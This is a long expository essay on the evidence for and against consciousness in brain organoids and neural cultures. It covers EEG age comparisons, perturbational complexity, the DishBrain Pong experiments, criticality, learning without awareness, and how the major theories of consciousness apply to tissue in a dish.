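The EEG of a very premature baby also alternates between large bursts and near silence. Trujillo and colleagues asked whether this pattern changes with age in organoids as it does in infants. They used a public dataset of 567 recordings from 39 infants aged 24 to 38 weeks, counted from the mother's last period. To protect the patients' privacy, the dataset gives 23 features of each recording, such as the number of bursts per hour, instead of the raw signals.

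The team kept 12 of these features. Most describe the timing and duration of bursts, and three describe how much of the signal lies in particular frequency bands. It dropped features that organoids lack, such as synchrony between the two hemispheres, and tried to avoid those that the skull distorts.

They then trained a regression model, using only infant recordings, to predict an infant's age from the 12 features. After training, they fixed all the model's parameters and applied it to the organoid recordings and to recordings from infants who were not in the training data.

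Before 25 weeks in culture, the model's estimates of the organoids' age were poor, as expected given that its training data contained almost no infants that young. After 25 weeks, the average estimate followed true age fairly well, though individual estimates varied a lot. The team also tried the model on mouse neurons, flat cultures of human neurons and cultures made from human fetal brain tissue. Predicted age rose significantly with true age only in the organoids and in infants left out of the training data, which shows that the model did not simply assign a higher age to any neurons that had spent longer in a dish.

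The number of bursts per hour was similar in both groups and rose with age, and the longest gaps between bursts also developed similarly. The typical burst duration differed in both its value and how it changed. Several other features changed inconsistently.

A match on features like these is weaker than a match between the signals themselves. Two songs can have the same number of notes per minute and the same longest pause but share no melody. If someone programmed a signal generator to reproduce the 12 features, the model would estimate an age for it too. The team also had to remove the features on which an organoid and an infant obviously differ before making the comparison. Even the shared features were not measured in quite the same way. An electrode under an organoid picks up activity within a fraction of a millimetre, whereas an electrode on a baby's scalp combines signals from a large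 area of cortex.

The shared pattern may also have a fairly simple cause. *Spontaneous activation of cortical somatosensory networks depresses their excitability* (Whitehead, Laudiano-Dray and colleagues, 2026) found that the cortex of preterm infants responds less to touch just after a spontaneous burst. This fits the idea that neurons excite one another until they all fire and are then briefly harder to excite. Any network of neurons that excite one another might alternate between bursts and silence for this reason, whatever else it can do.

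The comparison therefore suggests that some properties of early network activity seem to develop on a timetable that requires neither a body nor senses. Trujillo and colleagues explicitly do not claim that an organoid functions like a newborn or adult cortex. Their model also cannot be extended to adults, because a healthy adult's EEG contains no such bursts to count. Even a perfect match would not have shown whether infants at that age are conscious, because the model was trained on their ages.

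### The same rhythm in sleep and anaesthesia

Discover's *Brainwaves in Organoids?* raised an objection soon after the paper appeared. Two or three cycles per second is the frequency of delta waves, which in adults are typical of deep sleep and unconsciousness. The article speculated that an organoid allowed to mature would be "forever asleep", because it lacks the pathways that wake the cortex in a brain.

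Recordings from simpler tissue support the objection. *Stimulation triggers endogenous activity patterns in cultured cortical networks* notes that the slow alternation of activity and silence seen in sleep and anaesthesia also occurs in slices of cortex and in cultures of separated neurons that have reconnected at random. Cortical neurons thus seem to produce slow rhythms when nothing else drives them. The isolated hemispheres of the children who had a hemispherotomy showed much the same pattern on a larger scale.

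The objection defeats the argument that organoids have brain waves and are therefore probably conscious. It is a weaker argument that they are unconscious, because it also relies on one chosen feature, frequency. Slow rhythms also occur in quiet wakefulness and in some minimally conscious patients. To learn more, researchers would have to stimulate the tissue or try to wake it. A piece in Discover suggested that the right neurotransmitters in the fluid might wake it.

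### PCI in a culture of rat neurons

Andrea Lavazza and Marcello Massimini had already proposed stimulating organoids in their 2018 paper *Cerebral organoids: ethical issues and consciousness assessment*. They thought that organoids might one day become sentient to some degree and that PCI could in principle detect this, since it requires neither behaviour nor language. But PCI does not measure valence, so it cannot show that an organoid is sentient in the sense of having experiences that feel good or bad.

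Massimini then helped to test the method on simpler networks. In *Spontaneous and Perturbational Complexity in Cortical Cultures*, Colombi, Nieus and colleagues (2021) used nine flat, five-to-seven-week-old cultures of cortical neurons from rat embryos. They had separated the cells before growing them, so the networks had none of the cortex's layers or long-range connections.

They had to adapt the index to an electrode array. The principle stayed the same (send a pulse, mark where and when the response exceeds chance, and compress the result), but almost every quantity changed:

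| | Human patients | Rat cultures |
|---|---|---|
| Pulse | Magnetic, through the scalp | Electrical, at one site on the array |
| Repetitions | 150–250 | 120 |
| Signal | Current in the cortex, estimated from EEG | Spikes near each electrode |
| Places recorded | 1,000 or more points on the cortex | 60 channels, about 1.4 mm from edge to edge |
| Period after the pulse | 300 milliseconds | 500 milliseconds, in steps of 5 |
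| Entries in the matrix | More than 100,000 | 6,000 |

Colombi and colleagues measured each culture before and after adding carbachol, a drug that imitates acetylcholine, one of the chemicals that keep an awake brain active. If a culture's slow bursts resemble sleep, carbachol should shift its activity partway towards a waking pattern.

The spontaneous activity changed as the team expected. Slow waves weakened and the neurons fired less in unison, although they fired about as often as before. The team also calculated neural complexity, an older measure of spontaneous activity. They divided the electrodes into two groups, estimated how much the firing in one group revealed about the firing in the other, and repeated this for many divisions. Across the nine cultures, neural complexity rose by about 130%.

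PCI rose by only 22%. Much of the increase came from one culture, in which carbachol left a weak and sparse response. The entropy of its matrix fell from 0.55 to 0.21, and since the formula divides by entropy, its PCI rose even though the response did not look any more complex. Without this culture, the increase was 11% and no longer statistically significant. When the team calculated PCI from the slower field potentials instead of spikes, it barely changed, from 0.207 to 0.214. According to the team, similar manipulations raise PCI by about 80% in slices of cortex, and it roughly doubles in people between deep sleep and waking.

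Colombi and colleagues concluded that carbachol, a waking chemical, is not enough to make cultures respond to a pulse as brains do. In a slice or an intact brain, the first response sets off further waves. In the cultures, carbachol made the first response smaller, as it does in brains, but no later waves followed. The team suspects that these waves require strong local connections and feedback loops. They attribute the large rise in spontaneous complexity partly to noise, because neurons that hardly affect one another can produce highly varied activity.

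The experiment cannot establish that architecture is what the cultures lack, because it used only nine cultures and one drug. Colombi and colleagues suggest that a mixture of drugs might imitate waking better. An increase that was not statistically significant in eight cultures could also be real but small. Comparing the two measures is more informative than either alone, because a laboratory that recorded only spontaneous activity would have reported that its culture had become more than twice as complex, without finding that its response to a pulse had barely changed.

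The method is easy to misuse. Under carbachol, for example, one culture had a PCI of 0.35, which is above the 0.31 cut-off for patients. Colombi and colleagues warn against this comparison because the techniques and scales differ, and the table above supports their warning. The cut-off is based on human EEG, so it doesn't apply to 60-channel recordings from a layer of rat neurons.

### Pulses sent into human organoids

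Nobody appears to have published a comparable index for a human organoid. *Beyond mimicry*, a January 2026 framework for assessing intelligence in artificial systems, still describes measuring PCI in organoids as something researchers could do with stimulating electrodes. Ferraz, Muotri and Kihara (2025), in *Deciphering Complexity in Human Brain Organoids via a Novel Hurst Exponent Estimation*, measured a different kind of complexity in maturing organoids. They estimated the Hurst exponent, which expresses how long trends in a series tend to persist, directly from sequences of spikes, and found that its variability tracked maturation better than the exponent itself. Like neural complexity, this measure describes the pattern of activity but not how far the effects of a pulse spread.

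The most relevant experiment so far is by Nadimi, Gogineni and colleagues (2026), in *Stimulus-Evoked Network Dynamics in Human Cortical Organoids*. They placed three human cortical organoids on arrays of 4,096 electrodes and stimulated each organoid through a line of 26 or 29 electrodes, ten times per session at intervals of 30 seconds. They wanted to measure how many steps a signal travels through the network but could not, because the response came in one burst across the network, and electrodes far from the stimulation picked it up at practically the same time as those nearby.

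A burst like this would probably give a low PCI, like the single large wave that a pulse triggers in a sleeping person. But Nadimi and colleagues did not calculate the index, and their data are not ideal for it. The files did not record when each pulse occurred, so the team inferred the timing from the regular spacing of the bursts. Ten pulses per session were also too few for a reliable map of the connections between electrodes.

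Their other result would complicate any future attempt. They stimulated two of the organoids on each of the first four days and again on day 7. The third, a control of the same age, was first stimulated on day 7. That day, about 93% of the array responded in the control, compared with only about 10% in the other two. The first pulse still produced a strong burst in those two, but they did not sustain that response over the session. The finding is preliminary because it comes from only three organoids, but the control makes ageing an unlikely explanation.

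A PCI measurement averages the responses to a hundred pulses or more. If an organoid's response shrinks after the first few, the average will describe a fatigued network, and the score may depend on what the laboratory did to the tissue earlier in the week. The rat cultures showed no such decline, so the problem may be specific to the organoids or to the stronger stimulation. A 2025 preprint, *Electrical stimulation elicits space- and parameter-dependent spiking responses in human cortical organoids*, describes responses that differ with the place and type of stimulation, whereas these made little difference to PCI in people. A single score for an organoid would therefore mean little unless several positions and strengths gave similar values.

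### Firing in sequence without any input

Newer arrays have electrodes so close together that researchers can assign spikes to single neurons and study the order in which they fire. *Functional neuronal circuitry and oscillatory dynamics in human brain organoids* used such arrays to infer connections from the timing of spikes. It found that the connections were organized, with a few strong ones among many more weak ones. A benzodiazepine, which strengthens the effect of GABA, made the firing more uniform.

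In November 2025, a team led from the University of California, Santa Cruz, reported in *Nature Neuroscience* that neurons in human organoids fire in structured sequences. The organoids had matured for months without sensory input, according to Particle.news' *Lab-Grown Human Brain Organoids Reveal Preconfigured Neural Firing, Researchers Report*. The team concludes that a developmental programme sets up these sequences before any experience.

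In that account, "experience" means exposure to the outside world, so sequences that occur before it are not evidence for or against subjective experience. The account also compares the sequences to the brain's "default mode". The default-mode network links distant regions of a whole brain, and an organoid has no such regions, so "default" can only mean that the tissue produces the activity by itself.

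Sequences that recur without any outside input must come from how the neurons are connected and from the neurons' own properties. This finding weakens an argument sometimes made for the safety of organoid research, that tissue without senses can only produce noise. But ordered activity is not in itself a sign of consciousness, since isolated hemispheres keep some of it in a sleep-like state.

### Organoids that live for five years

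Another common reassurance is that organoids are immature. An August 2026 review, *Engineering brain organoids for functional validation and translational applications*, advises treating their rhythms as immature, simplified network properties and not as equivalents of developed circuits. Some scientists have thought that organoids cannot avoid being immature, because a network needs inputs and outputs to mature. *Human cerebral organoids and consciousness* called this an open question, since gene activity in organoids after two and a half months already resembled that of a fetal brain at 19 to 24 weeks.

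Faravelli, Antón-Bolaños and colleagues (2026), in *Human brain organoids record the passage of time over multiple years*, kept human cortical organoids alive for more than five years. According to Harvard, where the team works, the organoids are the size of a peppercorn, have over a million cells each, and lived three times as long as the previous record. NIH's *Brain organoid maturation is driven by a lifelike developmental clock* puts the longest survival at nearly six years.

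The team estimated the cells' age from DNA methylation, chemical marks on the DNA that change predictably over a lifetime. The Transmitter's *Five year old human brain organoids aged on schedule* reports that clocks built from samples of developing human cortex reliably predicted an organoid's age. Gene activity also came to resemble that of brains after birth. In Harvard's account, the organoids retained "memories" of their own histories, but these are molecular records inside cells, unrelated to remembering an event.

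Methylation age differs from the age that Trujillo and colleagues estimated, because methylation is a property of individual cells and their model used network activity. An organoid's methylation could track its actual age perfectly even if its networks never developed activity like a child's. Scientific American's *‘Mini brains’ kept alive for years appear to age like real brains* remarks that organoids have very little in common with a functional human brain.

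Electrical activity helped keep the long-lived organoids alive. ScienceAlert reports that the number of neurons declined over the years, but that the team preserved more of them with a fluid closer to the brain's own chemistry, which kept them firing. It is unknown whether their activity also became more complex, as measured by PCI, but testing them with a few hundred pulses might give a first answer.

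The five-year organoids make it unsafe to rule out consciousness on the ground that all such tissue is fetal, but they provide little positive evidence for it. To be conscious, an organoid with cells of that age would still have to stay awake without a brainstem, which the children's isolated hemispheres apparently could not do.

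## Learning and game play by neurons on electrode chips

In a closed loop, neurons' firing affects the stimulation they receive, so researchers can test whether the neurons change their activity in a way that brings about a particular outcome. If they do, the culture has learned in roughly the sense that psychologists use for animals. Studies of spontaneous bursts and responses to single pulses can't test this, because the firing they record has no consequences for the tissue. Learning seems closer to having a mind than a slow rhythm of firing does, which is probably why these systems became famous only after neurons were connected to a video game.

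### How a culture controls a paddle

Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues (2022), in *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience*, described a system they named DishBrain. They grew flat cultures of cortical neurons, some from mouse embryos and some from human stem cells. For the mouse cultures, the team put 800,000 cells on each chip, which is the number given in Monash University's *Brain cells in a dish learn to play Pong*. Human cultures usually started with about a million cells, although one method of growing them used only 100,000 neurons.

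The chip had about 26,000 electrodes in eight square millimetres. The team could record from 1,024 of them at once but used only eight to stimulate the cells.

The game was a simplified Pong in which a single paddle slid up and down one wall to intercept a bouncing ball. The eight stimulating electrodes encoded the ball's position. The ball's height relative to the paddle determined which electrode delivered the pulses, and its distance from the paddle's wall determined the pulse rate, which rose from 4 per second at the far wall to 40 per second at the paddle's wall.

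Other parts of the chip served as "motor regions", two for moving the paddle up and two for moving it down. Every ten milliseconds, software counted the spikes in these regions and moved the paddle in the direction with more activity. Cultures are rarely equally active on both sides, and an imbalance would have sent the paddle straight to one end. The software therefore rescaled the activity of each region but kept the rest of the decoder fixed.

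After a hit, all eight electrodes delivered the same burst together, at 100 pulses per second for a tenth of a second. After a miss, the culture received four seconds of pulses at random places and times, at twice the voltage. After a four-second pause, the ball set off again in a random direction. Milford, Shaw and Starke (2023) warn in *Playing Brains* that such stimulation might be unpleasant, which is a separate question from whether it changes what the neurons do.

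### Why random pulses might teach neurons anything

Food can motivate an animal to learn a task but not a culture of neurons, so the team based its feedback on the free energy principle, a theory developed mainly by the neuroscientist Karl Friston, who co-authored the paper. According to this theory, any system that maintains itself separately from its environment behaves as if it had a model of what causes its input, and tends to avoid input that is improbable under that model.

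"Surprise" has a technical meaning here. If the model gives an input *o* the probability *p(o)*, the surprise is −ln p(o). An input with a probability of one half has a surprise of about 0.7, and one with a probability of one in a hundred has a surprise of about 4.6. A network could not easily calculate this number, because it would have to consider every possible cause of the input. It could, however, reduce a related quantity, the variational free energy:

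F = −ln p(o) + D[q(s) ‖ p(s|o)]

Here *s* stands for the hidden causes, *q(s)* is the system's current estimate of them, and *D* measures how far that estimate is from the best one given the input. *D* is never negative, so *F* is never lower than the surprise. A system can reduce *F* by improving its estimate, or by acting on the environment so that the input becomes more predictable. The theory's term for the estimate is "belief", which here means only a probability distribution, such as the one a spam filter uses.

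When a culture playing Pong hits the ball, it receives the same burst of stimulation each time and the ball continues on its course. When it misses, it receives noise and the ball restarts unpredictably. If neurons tend to avoid unpredictable input, they should come to fire in ways that return the ball, even without a reward.

### How much the cultures improved

Each session lasted 20 minutes, and the team compared the first five minutes with the rest. It ran 138 sessions with 11 human cultures and 101 with nine mouse cultures. The controls included chips containing only nutrient fluid, living cultures that controlled the paddle "at rest" (without stimulation), and a computer simulation in which random noise moved the paddle. The team also tried kidney cells, which do not become electrically active.

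Only the neurons that received information about the ball improved. Their rallies became longer, and they missed fewer first serves. In the last 15 minutes, both the human and the mouse cultures had longer average rallies than any of the main controls. The human cultures started out worse than chips without cells, so part of their improvement was recovery from a poor start. Kagan and colleagues suggest that this early phase might be exploratory, but a poor initial match between the culture's activity and the decoder would produce the same result.

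A later analysis of the same kind of experiment gives a better idea of the size of the effect. Habibollahi, Kagan and colleagues (2023), in *Critical dynamics arise during structured information presentation*, found that cultures at rest made 0.749 hits for every miss, and cultures with full feedback made 0.898. The ratio was 20% higher with feedback, but this means the cultures hit about 47 balls in a hundred instead of 43.

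The original team also tested whether feedback mattered. In one version, the team replaced all feedback with silence, after which the ball restarted in a random direction. In another, a missed ball bounced off the wall behind the paddle and the game continued, so the culture received no distinct feedback for hitting or missing. Only cultures with the full feedback improved significantly during a session. Those with silence did better than those with no feedback, which suggests that interruption alone can have some effect.

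These comparisons make it likely that the neurons adapted, but the evidence has weaknesses. The p-value for the human cultures' improvement, about 4 × 10⁻¹⁹, seems to have been calculated as if all 138 sessions were independent, although many came from the same culture. The team did not assign conditions at random, and the experimenters knew which condition they were running. The most useful missing control is a culture that receives a recording of another culture's feedback, so that it gets the same pulses but cannot influence them. Kagan and colleagues list stimulation decoupled from the game as something to test.

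The experiment provides stronger evidence that the neurons learned than it does for the free energy principle. Feedback after hits and misses differed in voltage, rate and duration as well as in predictability. Rapid pulses can strengthen recently active synapses, which might stabilize whatever pattern led to a hit, while random pulses might disrupt the pattern that led to a miss. The team thinks this mechanism may be how the principle works in neurons, but the mechanism could also explain the result without the principle. As predicted, the neurons' activity became more disordered after random feedback, but it became even more disordered after silence, which produced less learning. The team calls these findings supportive but not conclusive.

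The cultures showed no robust improvement from one day to the next and appeared to relearn the task in each session.

Khajehnejad, Habibollahi and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Network Plasticity and Sample Efficiency in Biological Neural Cultures*, looked for a matching change in the network. They compared how strongly activity in 30 selected recording channels was correlated in the first and last two minutes of a session. Correlations rose during play but not at rest. However, cultures at rest received no pulses, so stimulation rather than learning could explain the change. The same paper compared the cultures with three machine learning algorithms. Each algorithm had 70 rallies to learn from, because a culture plays about 69 in 20 minutes, and the cultures did better. Such algorithms learn slowly at first, so this is evidence that the cultures adapted quickly, but it is little evidence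 of how well they could eventually play.

### The dispute over "sentience"

The 2022 paper defined sentience as being "responsive to sensory impressions" through adaptive internal processes. A thermostat that learns when a household gets up would arguably meet this definition, which does not require any experience, let alone one that feels good or bad.

Fuat Balci and other neuroscientists objected in a letter to *Neuron*, which had published the experiment. According to The Ethics Blog (2023), they argued that terms such as "sentient" and "intelligent" misrepresented the findings, and that the team had oversold the work's importance. They also pointed out that journalists rely mostly on a paper's abstract and claims of significance, which scientists then amplify in interviews.

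Others had already made similar points. In a comment for the Science Media Centre (2022), the neuroscientist Tara Spires-Jones called the results "super cool" but said they were simple circuit responses and unsurprising, since networks of neurons in the brain also adapt in this way. NeuroLogica Blog (2022) objected even to the word "playing", because the ball and paddle were one of hundreds of ways the researchers could have pictured the data. This is a fair objection to the label but not evidence against learning, and the same post accepts that predictable stimulation reinforced firing that happened to go in the right direction.

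In *Scientific communication and the semantics of sentience*, Kagan, Razi and colleagues (2023) replied that they had meant "sentient" to be deflationary. In the literature on the free energy principle, "sentient behaviour" is a technical term, as "surprise" and "belief" are. They pointed out that the published version of their earlier paper defined the term, that a preprint had been open to comment since 2021, and that researchers have proposed at least 71 definitions of intelligence. They agreed that the field needs shared terms and proposed that papers include glossaries.

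A definition settles what the authors meant by "sentience", but the technical sense was never cleanly separate from the ordinary one. The reply cites a 2020 paper titled "Sentience and the Origins of Consciousness" to support its usage, and mentions that work of this kind underlies collaborations to test theories of consciousness. A reader who connects "sentience" with experience is therefore not being careless. Karen Rommelfanger, Khara Ramos and Arleen Salles made a related argument in a third letter, which The Ethics Blog also describes. They doubted that a scientific term keeps its technical meaning once it enters public discussion, and asked whether scientists can treat their peers as their only audience.

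Both sides of the dispute could agree on all the data about the neurons' spikes and the rallies in the game. The experiment measured how the culture responded to stimulation and how those responses changed, but it did not test whether the culture experienced anything.

### Structured input and the critical state

The same cultures also provided data on criticality, a property that some researchers have linked more directly to consciousness. *Criticality, Connectivity, and Neural Disorder* describes criticality as a state between order and disorder. In a network of neurons, it lies between activity that dies out and activity that grows out of control, as in a seizure. Some researchers have reported that the human cortex is close to this state during consciousness and moves away from it during unconsciousness.

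The simplest measure of criticality is the branching ratio. If 100 neurons are active now and 90 are active a moment later because of them, the ratio is 0.9 and the activity will fade. If the ratio is above 1, activity grows, and at exactly 1 it stays steady on average. Habibollahi and colleagues also studied "avalanches", which are cascades of firing that exceed a threshold. At criticality, the distributions of avalanche sizes and durations follow power laws whose exponents have a fixed relation. The deviation from criticality coefficient measures how far the data depart from that relation. Avalanches of different durations should also have the same shape after rescaling, and the shape collapse error measures how much the rescaled shapes differ. Both the coefficient and the error are 0 in a critical system.

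They compared 209 sessions at rest with 327 sessions of play, using 41 cultures:

| | Rest | Full feedback | Silence | No feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Branching ratio | 0.914 | 0.956 | 0.970 | 0.960 |
| Deviation from criticality | 2.010 | 0.311 | 0.217 | 0.414 |
| Shape collapse error | 0.970 | 0.591 | 0.600 | 0.621 |
| Hits per miss | 0.749 | 0.898 | 0.868 | 0.787 |

The small difference between the branching ratios compounds with each step. If nothing else drove the network, the number of active neurons would fall from 100 to about 41 after ten steps (half a second) at a ratio of 0.914, and to about 64 at 0.956. In a separate set of 308 sessions, an algorithm given only the three criticality measures distinguished play from rest with 92% accuracy.

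The cultures in the column without feedback received pulses that encoded the ball's position. They were much closer to criticality than cultures at rest, but they did not play significantly better. Being near criticality was therefore not enough for learning, which also seemed to require feedback on the culture's activity. Across the 308 sessions, cultures nearer to criticality tended to play better, but the strongest correlation was 0.24, which accounts for only about 6% of the variation in performance.

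Habibollahi and colleagues attribute the shift to structured information. The comparison does not quite establish this, because the resting cultures received no stimulation. A culture that received only random pulses would show whether the shift requires structure or whether any regular supply of pulses would produce it. *Neuronal avalanche dynamics and functional connectivity elucidate information propagation in vitro* notes that cultured neurons do not always organize themselves into a critical state, and that networks may benefit from staying slightly below criticality.

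### Building up from simple systems

If a single layer of neurons can approach criticality, then criticality is a doubtful sign of consciousness. In *Embodied Neural Systems Can Enable Iterative Investigations of Morally Relevant States*, Kagan, Loeffler and colleagues propose a research programme based on this kind of reasoning. It would measure possible markers of consciousness in systems of very different complexity, from single cells and cultures to animals and people.

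Their reason is that when a volunteer reports an experience, her brain activity also reflects attention, memory and the effort of speaking, which are hard to separate from the experience itself. A culture doesn't prepare speech, and researchers can make it more complex one step at a time, or change its stimulation, and see when a marker appears. They suggest calling this "experimental neuroethics".

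They describe what some possible results would mean. If a marker of consciousness appears in people but never in animals or cultures, even after a thorough search, it may depend on structures that only people have. If it appears in a culture only under certain conditions, those conditions help identify what it requires. If it appears readily in a simple culture, it is unsuitable as the sole marker. Criticality, the only metric they work through, falls into this last group. They mention the capacity for suffering as another state that might matter morally but propose no measure of it.

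The argument about criticality has a premise that no electrode can test:

1. Simple cultures approach criticality when they receive structured input.
2. Simple cultures are not conscious.
3. So approaching criticality is not enough for consciousness.

The recordings support only the first claim. For the second, Kagan and colleagues rely on the absence of any evidence that simple cultures have morally relevant traits, and on the view that most people would consider such systems unconscious. That is a reasonable starting point, but someone confident that criticality is enough for consciousness could accept the same recordings and conclude that the cultures are conscious.

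This matters because the programme is also supposed to reveal when more complex cultures "start to show hallmarks" of morally relevant states and so need more ethical care. Under the proposal, a marker of consciousness is discredited if a simple culture shows it but is a warning if a complex one does, and the proposal does not specify how complex a culture must be for the marker to count as a warning. Without such a threshold, researchers could discard each marker as soon as a culture showed it, and no result would ever count as evidence of consciousness.

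The rule would have to be set before the results are known, preferably by people with no stake in them. Two of the four authors work for Cortical Labs and one of them owns shares in it, as they disclose. The company sells cultures, so it has an interest in the conclusion that a worrying marker means little.

The approach is still useful for ruling out bad arguments. After the Pong recordings, near-critical activity alone can't be taken as proof that an organoid is conscious. The marker may remain useful in hospitals, since a measure can distinguish conscious from unconscious people even if it doesn't indicate consciousness in other systems. The more promising candidates for the programme are measures that make this distinction in people and that simple tissue does not easily produce. The perturbational complexity index may be one, since it hardly rose in most of the rat cultures that received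 a waking chemical. Researchers could then test whether adding layers, linked organoids or closed-loop stimulation raises it.

### Did the tissue learn, or did the software?

A performance score measures the whole system, not just the neurons. If the encoding or decoding software adapts, the score can rise without any change in the neurons.

A pilot study led the DishBrain team to discover that its system was sometimes counting its own stimulation pulses as neural activity. In the study, an algorithm chose between different layouts of the motor regions, favouring those that had produced more hits. The team expected it to favour no layout on chips without living neurons, but it did. For the main experiment, the team kept the layout fixed and ignored recordings made while the chip was delivering a pulse.

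In later demonstrations, the software could account for more of the performance. In 2026 Cortical Labs used neurons to play Doom, a shooting game in which the player explores a maze and fights monsters. Software has to reduce the scene to a few patterns of pulses for the neurons, then translate their spikes into turns, steps and shots. If a culture can control the game, this connection works. Evidence of learning would require the comparisons used for Pong, such as cultures at rest and cultures without feedback. Researchers could also connect a new, untrained culture to the software after training. If it played just as well, the improvement would have come from the software.

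The Bristol Braille study does not claim that the tissue learned. The pulses encoded signals from a touch sensor, and no organoid received feedback on whether the software had identified the right letter. Software can decode a system's responses even if the system learns nothing, just as it could work out from the ripples on a pond where a stone had landed. Accuracy rose from 61% with one organoid to 83% with three, but this does not imply that the organoids cooperated, because combining several noisy readings usually gives a more accurate answer than using one.

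A 2026 study from Tokyo more strongly suggests that the tissue changed. Researchers stimulated organoids at two sites and tested whether they could tell the responses apart. After two weeks, they could do so only in networks of three linked organoids. If the method of analysis stayed the same, a difference that develops over time, and only in the larger networks, suggests a change in the tissue. Organoids also mature over two weeks, so determining whether stimulation caused the change requires a comparison with linked organoids of the same age that received none. Even if stimulation was the cause, the networks learned to respond differently to two inputs, which is simpler than learning to bring about an outcome.

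### Learning without awareness

Even if a culture definitely learned in an experiment with fixed software and every control in place, its learning would be weak evidence of consciousness, because nervous systems can learn a good deal without being conscious.

The closest parallel to the Pong study comes from the spinal cord. In the 1990s, James Grau and his colleagues cut rats' spinal cords so that the hind legs had no connection to the brain. They then gave one hind leg a mild shock whenever it extended. Within half an hour, the rats were keeping the leg bent, which reduced the number of shocks. As a control, which the Pong study lacked, other rats received the same shocks at the same moments regardless of their own leg's position, and they did not learn to keep it bent. This showed that the isolated cord had learned from the consequences of its own activity.

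Few people think an isolated stretch of spinal cord is conscious. People whose cords are completely severed say they feel nothing in their legs, although their leg reflexes continue. As with a disconnected hemisphere, such reports cannot prove that the cord itself feels nothing. But anyone who infers consciousness from simple learning in a dish should also infer it from simple learning in the cord.

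Experiments on people avoid that problem, because the learner can talk. In 1998, Robert Clark and Larry Squire played sounds to volunteers who were watching a silent film, and one of the sounds came just before a puff of air to the eye. When that sound overlapped with the puff, volunteers learned to blink in time whether or not they had noticed the connection. When a short gap separated the two, only those who had noticed the connection learned. Other psychologists have questioned how unaware the volunteers in such experiments really are. The volunteers were awake and heard the sounds, so the experiment concerns awareness of what one is learning, not consciousness in general.

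The difference between the two tasks suggests that some kinds of learning may be better evidence than others. *Living and Experiencing Response to Commentaries* defends a theory that the evolution of consciousness was driven by open-ended learning, in which an animal can keep forming new associations and building on them. The Pong cultures fall well short of this. They learned one relation between their firing and the pulses that followed, and had apparently lost it by the next session.

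## Theories of consciousness and the tests derived from them

If researchers knew which process produces experience in people, they could look for the same process in tissue that can neither behave nor report. *Theoretical Neurobiology of Consciousness Applied to Human Cerebral Organoids* (Owen, Huang and Duclos, 2023) compares organoids with unresponsive patients. A validated theory could reveal a capacity for consciousness in a patient whose behaviour gives no sign of it, so it might do the same for an organoid. Nobody has yet validated a theory well enough to do this. The leading theories also come mainly from experiments on adults, so applying them to organoids requires deciding which features of an adult brain are essential.

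### Integrated information theory

Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory identifies consciousness with a system's power to affect itself as a whole. Its central quantity, Φ (phi), measures how much more the system's present state specifies about its past and future than its parts do separately. Under the theory, any system with a Φ above zero is conscious to some degree, unless it overlaps with a system whose Φ is higher.

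An early version of Φ can be calculated by hand. Suppose two switches, A and B, each copy the other's setting at every step. The current settings of both switches show exactly how both were set a step earlier, which is 2 bits of information. A's current setting alone shows nothing about A's earlier setting, because A has just copied B, and the same is true of B. The whole specifies 2 bits and the parts specify 0 + 0, so Φ, the difference, is 2. If each switch kept its own setting instead, the whole would still specify 2 bits, but the parts would specify 1 + 1 and Φ would be 0.

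In a larger system, calculating Φ requires finding the division into parts that makes this difference smallest. There are 2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1 ways to divide *n* elements into two groups. For a culture of 200,000 neurons, that number has more than 60,000 digits, so nobody can calculate the culture's Φ, and any verdict has to rely on general features of the tissue.

Neurons in a dish connect in loops, which is enough for a Φ above zero. Integrated information theory therefore seems to imply that a flat culture, an organoid and an assembloid are all at least a little conscious. Wood, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Facing the possibility of consciousness in human brain organoids*, describe the theory's threshold for consciousness as exceptionally low and point out that it does not require many neurons. But Φ would probably be small in tissue that mostly alternates between silence and bursts, since such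 a network has few distinct states. The theory also implies that an assembloid might contain several minds. If only a few fibres joined two organoids, each organoid could have a higher Φ than the pair, and there would be two small experiences and no larger one.

The low threshold has also led to the best-known objection to the theory. In 2014 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson pointed out that Φ can be very large in systems that hardly anyone would consider conscious. One example is logic gates connected as an expander graph, a network with few links per node in which separating any two large parts cuts many links. Such a system might only check data for errors, but with enough gates its Φ would be higher than a brain's. Tononi accepted this conclusion and added that even a flat square grid of simple gates would be conscious if it were large enough.

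A flat culture is roughly a biological version of that lattice, so someone who finds a conscious lattice absurd has no reason to trust the theory about cultures. In 2023 more than a hundred researchers signed an open letter that called the theory pseudoscience and objected, among other things, to its implication that organoids are likely to be conscious. But a strange implication does not refute the theory, because people's intuitions about what is conscious come from dealing with animals and other people, and may be unreliable for lattices and cultures.

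### Theories about processing in the cortex

The global neuronal workspace theory starts from the fact that the brain does much of its work in specialized, unconscious processes. According to Stanislas Dehaene and his colleagues, information becomes conscious when neurons with long-range connections, many of them in the prefrontal and parietal cortex, amplify it and make it available to many of these processes at once. They call this sudden amplification "ignition". For example, a driver who consciously sees a red light can brake, remember the light and mention it to a passenger. Dehaene and Naccache (2026) describe their account of consciousness as "purely computational", so on their account, whether a system is made of living tissue does not determine whether it is conscious.

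A flat culture has no specialized processes to receive a broadcast signal, and neither does an organoid that models one region. An assembloid could have a workspace in principle, but its regions would have to do different jobs and use the signals they received from one another. Wood and colleagues treat the spread of excitation across distributed networks as a kind of broadcasting, which they say organoids already show to some extent. This seems to confuse the spread of activity with the spread of information. If all the neurons fire together whatever the input, as they nearly do in an organoid's bursts, their firing carries no information about the input.

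When an image reaches the eye, activity sweeps forward through the visual areas in about a tenth of a second. Victor Lamme's recurrent processing theory holds that this sweep is unconscious, and that the person sees the image when later areas send signals back to earlier ones, which combines separate features such as colours and edges into objects. On this theory, the prefrontal cortex is needed only for reporting what the person sees. If feedback loops were sufficient by themselves, even a flat culture of neurons would count as conscious. In *The Case Against Organoid Consciousness* (2024), however, the philosophers Croxford and Bayne interpret Lamme as requiring loops that bind representations of features into representations of objects. A culture that represents no features would not meet this requirement.

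According to higher-order theories, a state such as seeing red is conscious only if the system also represents itself as being in that state. A flat culture or an organoid of a single brain region has no known part that monitors another. One half of an assembloid receives signals from the other, but that is not enough for it to represent the other half's state, since a muscle also receives signals from a nerve without representing the nerve's state.

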